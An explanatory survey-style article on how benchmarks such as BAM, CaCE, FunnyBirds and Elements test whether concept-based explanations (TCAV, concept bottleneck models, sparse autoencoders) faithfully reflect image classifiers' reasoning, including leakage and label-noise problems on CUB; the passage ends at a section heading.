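# Concept-controlled, label-free and object-centric benchmarks for concept-based explanations of image models

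## What concept-based explanations claim, and how a benchmark can test the claim

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image model's output in terms of concepts, which are visual features that people can recognise, such as a colour, a texture, a part or an object. It usually takes the form of a short list of concepts, each with a weight. Heatmaps, the more familiar kind of explanation, mark the pixels that most affected an output, but don't show whether the colour, shape or texture there made the difference. A list such as "yellow belly, black crown" names the features, but it may be plausible without matching the computation inside the model. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of images with a scoring rule, can test whether the list matches that computation.

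Suppose a neural network sorts photographs of birds by species and labels one "American goldfinch". The bird has a yellow belly, a black crown and black wings. The first part of the network, the backbone $f$, turns the image $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, the activations $f(x)$. The network's own head, $g$, turns those numbers into one score per species. None of the $d$ numbers has a name, so concept-based methods add a concept layer $\pi$, which converts the activations into scores for $K$ concepts. Many also add a final classifier $h$ that computes the species from those scores, which makes the whole chain $h(\pi(f(x)))$. This notation follows *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026). Other papers use the same letters for different steps.

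### Five explanations of one goldfinch

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from example pictures. An analyst gathers photographs of yellow-bellied birds and a batch of random photographs, runs both through $f$, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV), $v$. The importance of the concept for class $k$ is the directional derivative

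$$S_k(x) = \nabla g_k(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

which is the rate at which the goldfinch score rises as the activations move along $v$. The share of goldfinch photographs with a positive $S_k$ is the final figure, so the explanation would read: "moving towards yellow belly raises the goldfinch score in, say, nine goldfinch photographs out of ten". It describes the class and says little about any single picture. Random photographs also yield a vector, and for that reason Kim and colleagues refit each CAV many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its figure differs reliably from one half.

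Unlike a CAV, which leaves the network unchanged, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the concepts built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer to hold one unit per concept, train each unit on human concept labels, and compute the class from those units. The explanation for the goldfinch is then the list of scores ("yellow belly 0.97, black crown 0.94") and the weights that $h$ gives them. A person can overwrite a score and see how the predicted species changes. Koh and colleagues tested this on Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 (CUB), 11,788 photographs of 200 species with attribute labels, from which they kept 112 concepts. Their jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network of that time, and got about 3% of the concept labels wrong.

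That recipe needs concept labels on the training images, which few datasets have. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) keep a trained backbone frozen and build the concept layer from a bank of CAVs $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Each CAV is fitted on 50 pairs of images, which may come from another dataset. The score for concept $i$ is the projection $\langle f(x), c_i\rangle / \lVert c_i\rVert^2$, and a sparse linear $h$ maps the scores to classes. In one example, the class "rose" goes with the concepts flower, thorns and red. If the backbone is CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, its text encoder can produce the vector for "yellow belly" from the words alone.

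On CUB, this post-hoc CBM reached 58.8% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the original network. A hybrid version recovered most of the difference by adding a residual term, a second path from the activations directly to the class. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that the residual makes the model less faithful to its own bottleneck. Even without the residual, a post-hoc CBM replaces $g$ with a new classifier, so its weights describe the new model and don't show whether the original network relied on the yellow belly.

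The remaining two families do not use concept names. In unsupervised concept discovery, the analyst stacks the activations of many images or patches into a matrix $A$ and factorises it approximately as $A \approx UC$, where the rows of $C$ are concept directions and $U$ records how strongly each direction is present in each image or patch. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recasts the existing extraction methods in this form. The methods differ mainly in their constraints, which *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) lists: K-means clustering allows one concept per row of $U$, principal component analysis requires directions at right angles, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative entries. For the goldfinch, the result might be "direction 17 contributed most", with a panel of image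 patches that strongly activate that direction. A person looks at the patches, sees yellow feathers, and names the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) belongs to the same tradition, with a much larger dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it as

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}^{\top}(a - b)), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}^{\top} z + b,$$

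where $a$ is the activation vector, $\hat{a}$ its reconstruction, and $z$ a longer vector in which only a few entries, called latents, are active. The goldfinch becomes a handful of active latents out of perhaps thousands. Naming them is harder than it sounds, because one concept can split across several latents. "Striped belly", for instance, may correspond to a latent for stripes together with a latent for the belly region. Training an SAE also rewards only sparsity and good reconstruction, so how much a latent matters for the species is a further question.

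### Three claims that go by the name "faithful"

All five explanations invite the reader to believe more than one thing, and papers use the word "faithful" for each of them.

Concept correctness is the claim that a score labelled "yellow belly" tracks whether the image shows a yellow belly. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it minimises the expected error $\mathcal{L}(\pi(f(x)), c)$ between the predicted concepts and the true concepts $c$ on images from the task. This definition does not involve the classifier $h$.

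Model faithfulness is the claim that the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) measures it with a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. The closer the prediction is to the model's output, the more faithful the explanation. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead disturbs the concept inside the network, for example by subtracting the activations' component along $v$, and measures how much the output changes. In *FaCT* (2025), faithfulness means that the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation.

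Object grounding is the claim that the score depends on the object or part that carries the concept. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) calls this "faithfulness": the concept response should shift when a mask hides the relevant region. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) calls the same property "locality" and finds that standard CBMs generally lack it.

An explanation of why an image is classified as a goldfinch can be faithful to the model even when its concept scores are wrong, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a CBM's "yellow belly" unit in fact responds to the black crown. Since $h$ computes the species from the concept scores, the listed scores and weights reproduce the output exactly, and the explanation passes a test of model faithfulness. But if we paint the belly grey and leave the bird's head unchanged, the score stays high, so it is wrong about the belly and does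 not depend on it. Conversely, a CAV may track belly colour perfectly, and respond to the belly itself, while the network's classification head uses the beak to predict the species.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined a concept embedding model, a variant of the concept bottleneck model that keeps a learned vector for each concept alongside its visible score. The visible scores agreed with 94.9% of the concept labels. But the model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a linear classifier restricted to the visible scores identified 69.7%, so part of the model's decision bypassed the scores a user can inspect. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random place. Blurring the body part also changed the predicted species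 in 19.4% of cases.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the word refers to an incompletely specified relation between model and explanation. On that view, the measures differ because each fills in choices that the word leaves open, not only because of sloppiness. A method can therefore be faithful under Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition and unfaithful under Kumar and Ahuja's without contradiction, since each result applies only to the definition used.

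### Why ordinary test photographs do not settle the matter

The obvious test of a concept layer, counting its correct scores on held-out photographs, can mislead because concepts often occur together. If nearly every yellow-bellied bird in the collection also has a black crown, a black-crown detector will score well as a yellow-belly detector. Koh and colleagues warn in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that has learned spurious correlations. Similarly, in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, pictures of wine glasses often contain a dining table as well. Klotz and colleagues argue that an SAE latent can also correlate with an attribute because of the background or an accompanying feature, without encoding the attribute.

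The labels are a second obstacle, and a serious one on CUB. A single crowd worker annotated each photograph. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that these class-level labels match the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to the annotations that the workers were surest of raised the figure only to 84%. Some of the disagreement is error, but much of it has other causes: legs hidden behind a branch still count as "present" if the species has them, and the vote erases differences between males and females.

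A concept layer that followed what each photograph shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, so the rest of a 94.9% concept accuracy has to come from recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the per-image concept annotations alone, without the images, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because noise in the annotations lowers it and an image may contain degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label misses. Still, the gap is too wide for accuracy alone to show that a model bases its decisions on its named concepts.

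The last difficulty, which better labels would not remove, is that nobody knows the model's true reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, attributes the lack of ground truth to this difficulty, since establishing it would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. Human judgement is a poor substitute, because how plausible an explanation seems to a person need not match how faithful it is to the model. If an explanation attributes the network's identification of a goldfinch to a twig, a person looking at the picture cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or accurately describes a bad network.

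### Leakage

Leakage is a likely source of the gap between 37.5% and 70%, and it is specific to models with a concept layer. It is information beyond the named concepts that passes through the concept scores and helps predict the class. Training can exploit small differences in these scores. For example, if the "yellow belly" score is 0.91 for goldfinches and 0.88 for yellow warblers, $h$ can separate the species by a difference that has nothing to do with bellies.

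*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with two artificial datasets whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the class. A CBM with graded concept scores still classified with high accuracy. When the scores were forced to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this concepts-task leakage from interconcept leakage, in which the score for one concept also carries information about another.

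Papers disagree on whether yes-or-no scores prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models with such scores as free of leakage by definition, provided that concept learning is independent of the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had already warned that leakage may persist whatever form the scores take. The CUB audit supports the warning, at least for class-level labels. After the concept embedding model's scores were rounded, species could still be recovered from them with 69.5% accuracy, compared with 69.7% before rounding. Each species has its own fixed row of 112 labels, so a row of zeros and ones is enough to identify it. With per-image labels, rounding reduced the accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%.

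Saralajew and colleagues also investigated where leaked information enters the model. In their test model, replacing a backbone that draws on the whole image with one limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels cut the recoverable species accuracy from 72% to 43%, which is close to what the annotations themselves support. They caution that the swap may change more than the field of view. They do not regard all leakage as a defect, since a concept list too short to separate the species may need some. Leakage becomes a problem when people credit the extra accuracy to the named concepts. Accuracy is weak evidence that a model relies on those concepts, since Schmalwasser and colleagues found that concept layers made of random directions reached competitive accuracy.

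### What benchmarks supply in place of the missing truth

A concept-controlled benchmark uses images built or edited so that the experimenter knows which concepts are present and can change them one at a time. The known difference between two images stands in for the missing ground truth. If an edit turns a goldfinch's yellow belly grey and changes nothing else, the "yellow belly" score should fall and the "black crown" score should stay the same. Klotz and colleagues apply this logic to SAEs, where latents matched to the removed attribute should switch off and those matched to the added attribute should switch on. The test mainly measures concept correctness, though the change in the species score also shows whether the output depends on the belly. Its weakness is that the edit may change more than intended or produce a bird unlike any in the training photographs.

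A label-free benchmark needs no human annotation of concepts in images. It can instead use the model's own output as the reference, since that is available for every image. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate test does this, and they check the measure itself by testing whether explanations made of random concepts score worse, as they should. Such a test measures model faithfulness. It can establish that a set of directions accounts for the goldfinch score, but not whether "yellow belly" is the right name for one of them.

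An object-centric benchmark has ground truth for individual objects or parts, not just for the whole image. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts, and COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, includes outlines of individual objects. With these annotations, an experimenter can hide the belly, then hide a patch of equal size elsewhere, and compare the effects on the "yellow belly" score. This tests object grounding but does not measure how much weight the score has in the species decision.

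The three terms describe how a test's images were made, whether people annotated concepts in them, and what the ground truth refers to, so two of them can apply to the same benchmark. A pair of street scenes that differ only in whether a dog is present is concept-controlled, and it is also object-centric if the ground truth refers to the dog itself. Images generated from the prompt "a bird with a yellow belly" are label-free and are meant to be concept-controlled, but this relies on the generator following the prompt.

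"Label-free" can also describe how a model is trained, as in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023). The method prompts the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter in recognising each class, filters the list, and uses CLIP to score every training image against every phrase. It then trains the concept layer so that each unit's pattern of activation across the images resembles CLIP's pattern for its phrase, discards units that match poorly, and fits a sparse final classifier with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The model reached 74.3% accuracy on CUB without using any of the dataset's attribute labels. CLIP's scores, including its mistakes, replace human concept labels throughout. A model trained this way can still be tested against CUB's human annotations, and a label-free benchmark can also score a model trained on concepts that people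 labelled by hand.

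## Adding or removing known objects and parts: BAM, CaCE and FunnyBirds

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to remove the feature from the image and run the model again. Researchers usually approximate this by covering pixels, for example by putting a grey patch over a goldfinch's yellow belly and recording how far the goldfinch score falls. But the network saw no such images in training, so the score may fall because the yellow is gone or because the image is strange. Three early concept-controlled benchmarks, published between 2019 and 2023, avoid the patch by controlling how the images are made. BAM pastes objects into scenes, CaCE compares images that differ in a single concept, and FunnyBirds renders cartoon birds with parts missing.

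### Why masked pixels mislead

Attribution methods give every pixel an importance score. The deletion test replaces pixels in order of their supposed importance, and a method does well if the class score falls quickly. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with over 15 attribution methods. The ranking of the methods changed with the choice of replacement, which could be black, an average colour, random noise or shuffled image content.

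The problem appears even in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so it does not come from the complexity of neural networks. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value score best. In the same model, adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by an amount that depends only on $w_i$ and the noise, so methods based on the plain gradient score best.

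The reverse test, insertion, starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings are more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of a method's score comes from images far from anything in the training data. They also found that replacements that remove more information make images less natural, even when a generative model fills in the missing pixels. Their own proposal, a replacement computed separately for each network, reduces this trade-off but does not eliminate it. Tests that delete a concept from the activations, instead of pixels from the image, may produce activations that are just as unfamiliar to the network.

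### BAM: objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained pairs of models in which a feature has to matter more to one model than to the other, and checked whether explanations reflect the difference. This comparison doesn't require knowing exactly how much the feature matters to either model.

Yang and Kim built the images for BAM (short for "Benchmarking Attribution Methods") by cutting objects out of COCO photographs, scaling them to between a third and a half of the scene, and pasting them at random places into scene photographs from MiniPlaces. They paired ten object classes, such as dog and backpack, with ten scene classes, such as bedroom and bamboo forest, and made 1,000 images for each pairing, or 100,000 in total. They left out scenes that already contained one of the objects. Every image has both an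 object label and a scene label, so the same images can be used to train one classifier that names the object and another that names the scene.

Removing the objects cut the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The scene classifier's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A sound explanation method should therefore give the dog far more importance for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

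To vary an object's importance more finely, Yang and Kim defined its commonality $k$ as the share of classes in which it appears. If every bamboo forest contains a dog and no other scene does, $k$ is 0.1 and the dog identifies the class. If every scene contains a dog, $k$ is 1 and the dog doesn't help to distinguish the classes. They trained ten scene classifiers, with $k$ running from 0.1 to 1.0, and then removed the dog from the bamboo forests. This lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points, in no clear order, for $k$ up to 0.6, and by at most two points from 0.7 upwards. Yang and Kim describe the loss as generally shrinking as $k$ grows, but their figures look more like a single drop between 0.6 and 0.7. The results therefore support ranking the dog as more important at a low $k$ than at a high one, but not at 0.2 than at 0.4, for example.

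The main measure is the model contrast score,

$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2),$$

where $f_1$ is the model that needs concept $c$ more and $G_c$ is the importance that the explanation method gives to the concept. For a heatmap, $G_c$ is the average importance of the pixels inside the object's outline. Yang and Kim tested six heatmap methods and one concept-based method, TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"). TCAV is the CAV method of Kim and colleagues.

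TCAV showed the largest contrast between the object and scene classifiers, and Grad-CAM, a heatmap computed from the network's last convolutional layer, was a close second. TCAV's scores also correlated best with the loss of accuracy across the ten values of $k$. The maps from guided backpropagation, another heatmap method, hardly changed from model to model and showed the dog's edges whether or not the classification depended on the dog.

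Two further measures apply to single images, so they cannot test TCAV, which describes whole classes. The first is the share of images in which a heatmap gives a useless pasted object less importance than the part of the scene it covers. For the second, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch and optimised it until it barely changed the model's output. Most heatmap methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the patch much more importance than the original region in over 80% of the images.

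BAM's evidence about concept-based explanations comes from one method and one measure. The measure gives a high score to a large difference in the right direction, whether or not the size of that difference is correct.

### CaCE: the effect of a concept, all else being equal

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a concept affects a classifier's output. It addresses confounding, where two concepts that occur together can look equally important even if the model uses only one of them.

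Suppose a model outputs 1 when it detects sand and 0 otherwise, and ignores everything else. We give it 1,000 photographs, half of them with sand. Of the 500 pictures with an umbrella, 450 have sand, so the mean output is 450/500 = 0.9. Of the 500 without one, 50 have sand, so the mean is 50/500 = 0.1. The observed difference is 0.8, even though the model ignores umbrellas. If we add an umbrella to every picture that lacks one, the mean output over all 1,000 pictures is 0.5, because half of them have sand. If we instead remove every umbrella, the mean is still 0.5, so the causal effect of the umbrella is 0.

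The general definition is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)],$$

where $f(I)$ is the model's output for image $I$. The expression $do(C=1)$ means that the experimenter makes the concept present, as opposed to picking out images that happen to contain it. The letter $g$ stands for the process that produces the images, and the effect can depend on it, since an umbrella pasted onto a finished photograph casts no shadow. The definition also supposes that one concept can change while the rest stay put, which fails for concepts that exclude each other. And because CaCE is an average, a concept that raises the score in half the images and lowers it equally in the rest has an effect of 0.

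Goyal and colleagues computed exact effects on images that they could edit. In one set, each image shows a red or green bar, and the classifier decides whether it is horizontal or vertical. Another set follows BAM in placing an object at a fixed position in some pictures of bathrooms and showers, and the classifier names the room. They picked these two rooms because classifiers confuse them, and the classifier tended to ignore the object when the rooms were easy to tell apart. They varied how often the colour or object appeared in each class to produce classifiers that depended on it to different degrees.

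| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Coloured bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Coloured bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Coloured bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms with pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms with pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
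| Rooms with pasted object | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms with pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The observed difference is too large in every row. TCAV's 0.76 is less directly comparable with an effect of 0.00 than 0.21 is, because a TCAV score is a share of images, not a change in output. Still, anyone who saw a score of 0.76 would think that colour matters to a classifier that ignores it. Goyal and colleagues blame the correlation between concept and class. TCAV also counts only the sign of a derivative, so tiny positive derivatives on most images are enough for a high score.

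The BAM and CaCE results on TCAV are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Within each set of images, TCAV's scores never fall as the true effect rises, so TCAV ranks the models correctly, which earns it a good result on BAM. But on the room images, the scores rise only from 0.72 to 1.00 while the true effect rises from 0.13 to 0.69, so they are a poor measure of how much a concept matters.

For photographs that nobody can edit directly, Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs that differ in one concept. On the room pictures, one version of this method estimated the concept's effect at 0.65 in the most biased set, close to the true value of 0.69, while another, which starts from a real photograph, gave only 0.35. A generator can also learn the confounding that it should remove, for instance by drawing cars whenever it draws bicycles.

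### FunnyBirds: removing a part without leaving a hole

Pasting works for whole objects, but beaks and tails are harder to add or remove cleanly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) therefore built the birds in *FunnyBirds* from scratch in 3D software. Each bird has a neutral body with one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with background objects, lighting and viewpoint varied at random. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

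To remove a beak, the software renders the scene again without it, showing whatever was behind the beak. A network trained only on complete birds would never have seen one without a beak, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts at random from the birds in half of the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, and the training treats all of them as equally correct. The researchers also checked that no network could classify images with all the parts removed better than chance, so the background does not help identify the species.

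To compare different kinds of explanation, the benchmark first converts each one into importance scores for parts. For a heatmap, the tail's importance is the sum of the pixel scores inside its outline, which is widened slightly to include the edges. A part counts as important if its share of the total exceeds a threshold. Hesse and colleagues then score the explanation on three qualities.

Completeness combines four checks. The highlighted parts should include enough to identify the species. Removing every other part should leave the prediction unchanged, and removing the highlighted parts should change it. The explanation should leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%, because otherwise an explanation could do well by highlighting everything.

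Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the true one. The software removes each part in turn, records the drop in the class score, and computes the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between these drops and the claimed importances for image $n$. The final score is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

where SD stands for "single deletion". A score of 0.5 therefore means no relation at all, which is easy to miss when reading the results.

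Contrastivity concerns how explanations of the same bird should differ depending on the species being explained. If a bird shares its beak and wings with one other species and its tail and feet with another, an explanation for the first species should give more weight to the beak and wings, and an explanation for the second should give more to the tail and feet.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 pairings of explanation method and network, a selection of which follows. All the networks date from before 2025.

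| Explanation | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Chefer LRP | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

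The top-scoring network, BagNet, scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap can describe it almost exactly. The two rows for Grad-CAM show how much a score depends on the network being explained. Correctness was the weak point throughout: the best score, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58, and Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to only 0.10. The test itself may account for part of the shortfall, because it removes parts one at a time, which, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, assumes that each part contributes separately. If a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify it, removing either one may change little, and both will look unimportant.

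None of the 24 pairings involves a CAV, a concept bottleneck model or unsupervised concept discovery. Nearly all the methods produce heatmaps or similar maps of important pixels, and the benchmark considers parts only at the scoring stage. ProtoPNet comes closest to a concept-based explanation. It classifies a bird by matching patches of the image to prototypes, which are stored patches from the training images. Its correctness of 0.24 means that the parts it rated highly tended to matter less. Hesse and colleagues also inspected 1,000 of its matches and found that the patch and its prototype touched the same body part in only 510, while 26.3% of the patches touched no part of the bird.

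### Concept models on FunnyBirds in 2025 and 2026

FunnyBirds is now a routine test for heatmaps, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the original protocol and the three networks supplied with it. Designers of prototype models use the dataset too. *Tell me why* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring it: masking creates unnatural images, and the part labels of photographs are imprecise. CUB, for example, marks each body part with a single point, so evaluators have to draw a box of fixed size around the point, which may not fit the part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses the exact outlines in FunnyBirds to check whether a prototype stays with the same part from image to image, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) compares several prototype models on the dataset. Models that explain by similarity can do better than ProtoPNet did, as *SIC*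 (2025) reports a correctness of 0.72 and a contrastivity of 0.95 for a newer one. *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies the approach to synthetic medical images.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) brought concept vectors to the FunnyBirds benchmark. It builds each CAV by averaging the activations for image segments that show the concept and subtracting the average for other segments. It then uses the CAVs to draw a heatmap for each concept. With the five bird parts as its concepts, ConEx scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity on ResNet-50, 0.02 to 0.04 above the best heatmap method on each measure.

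Those margins are small. Grad-CAM's contrastivity on ResNet-50 is 0.68 in ConEx's comparison and 0.78 in the original one, and this difference is larger than any of the leads. By the original formula, a correctness of 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28, even though the measure favours ConEx. ConEx weights each concept by blanking out its region and recording how far the class probability drops, which is close to what the benchmark does. Elisha and colleagues also supplied the five parts as concepts, so the result doesn't test the concepts that ConEx finds on its own.

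*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) uses FunnyBirds to test concept bottleneck models. It holds out ten of the 50 species at a time, chosen so that every beak, tail and wing still appears in training and the held-out species are new combinations of familiar parts. A model that looks at each part should handle these species well, but one that guesses the tail from the beak will make mistakes.

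Ngo and colleagues' jointly trained CBM identified the parts of familiar species with 94% to 99% accuracy. On the new species, accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. They then looked up the model's predicted parts in the table that defines the species and accepted ("certified") a decision only if exactly one species matched. On new species, 93% of the CBM's certified decisions were wrong, as were 94% of those from a concept embedding model.

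This is partly because many test birds lack a part and the models had learned to predict parts that are not visible in the image. But 90% of the CBM's certified decisions on complete birds were still wrong. Retraining the CBM only on visible parts, and ignoring any part that a separate part-finder could not locate, reduced this to 60%.

Ngo and colleagues tested whether the model was inferring one part from another by hiding the other part. When the other part was visible, the CBM was 5.5 percentage points more likely, on average, to mistake a part for the one that usually appeared with that other part in training. The effect is modest, and they present it as one cause among others. The remedy that worked was to crop out each part and read it in isolation. With local crops, only 0.4% of the certified decisions were wrong, and the model certified 52% of the images, compared with 46% for the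 CBM.

In this experiment, a fixed table determines the species from the part readings, so the explanation matches the decision by construction. Concept correctness and object grounding failed, and a test on familiar species would have missed both failures.

### Rendered birds and photographs

Results on cartoon birds may not carry over to photographs. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset does not fully represent natural images, and they recommend using it alongside tests on photographs. They argue, as Yang and Kim do for BAM, that a method that cannot explain a network trained on simple, controlled images is unlikely to do better on complicated ones. Hesse and colleagues also tried photographic backgrounds and textured body parts, and their results barely changed.

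The argument is stronger for failures than for successes, because a good score on an easy test is weak evidence of a good score on a hard one. Even a failure can come from a quirk of the dataset. For example, the parts of a FunnyBird are small, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that this may be why coarse heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's were rated incomplete.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB, a set of bird photographs with unreliable concept labels. When a model does badly on such data, either the model or the labels may be at fault. The paper instead proposes another synthetic dataset, made up of fictional robots with nine body parts and a known rule that determines a robot's type from its parts. Researchers can add label noise or leave out a concept at will to separate the effects of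 bad labels from the model's own failures. SUB, a set of bird images with one attribute replaced, attempts similar control with more realistic images.

The weakness that FunnyBirds exposed also appears in photographs. The best evidence comes from Ngo and colleagues, who ran the same comparison on both cartoons and photographs. On CUB photographs of species absent from training, the model that reads each body region in isolation again made fewer wrong certified decisions. Its rate was about 10 percentage points lower than that of a model that pools features from the same regions, and about 6 points lower than that of a prototype model. The lead over the prototype model disappeared when the bird's head was hidden.

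The improvement was smaller on photographs of real traffic signs, where isolated reading reduced the share of wrong certified decisions from 99.8% to 67%. Ngo and colleagues call this remaining error rate far too high. Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms, and the few, clearly distinct beaks and tails in FunnyBirds give a model little practice at reading pictograms.

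## Elements: synthetic shapes for testing concept activation vectors

A TCAV score depends on the network, the layer where the analyst looks for the concept, and the example images that define the concept. BAM and CaCE checked only the final score, so experimenters could not tell which of these factors had made a score wrong. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced Elements, a set of synthetic images that allows experimenters to vary each factor separately.

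Kim and colleagues had already tested TCAV on images for which the correct explanation was partly known. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, replaced a chosen share of the captions with random words, and trained a network for each of four shares. A network that still did well on photographs without captions must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched this evidence. But the test compares only two concepts, and they have little in common. Elements covers a harder case, in which every object has several concepts and some of them tend to occur together.

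### What an Elements image contains

Each image shows several simple shapes, called elements. Seven properties define an element: colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, position and texture shift. Texture shift moves the pattern slightly, so that spots, for example, aren't always the same distance from the shape's edge.

The standard version has four elements per image, six colours, five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus and cross) and three textures (solid, spots and diagonal stripes). A simple version drops three colours and the cross. Every combination of two or three concepts is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", which makes 69 classes in the simple version. An image can belong to many classes. An image with a striped circle and a solid triangle contains stripes and a triangle but no striped triangle, so the network has to recognise which concepts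 belong to the same element.

Nicolson and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network that reached 99.98% accuracy on new images. They argue that a network can't be this accurate without using colour, shape and texture correctly, so the class definitions show how each concept affects the output. Their argument holds only if the concepts vary independently. If every red shape in the training images were a triangle, for example, a network could treat red as evidence of a triangle without making mistakes.

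The experimenter can separately influence what the network learns, through the training images and class definitions, and what a concept vector captures, through the probe set of images used to fit it. Suppose a vector labelled "red" also responds to stripes. The network may have merged the two concepts because most red elements in training had stripes, or the red probe images may have happened to show stripes. We can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Any systematic difference between vectors comes from the probe sets if we fit them in the same network, and from the network if we keep the probe images fixed and change the training data.

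These experiments need many versions of the dataset, so it helps that an Elements image takes 0.004 seconds to generate, compared with 4 seconds for an image in CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D shapes. Schmalwasser and colleagues later used Elements, whose concepts are known, to test post-hoc CBMs.

### From probe images to a sensitivity score

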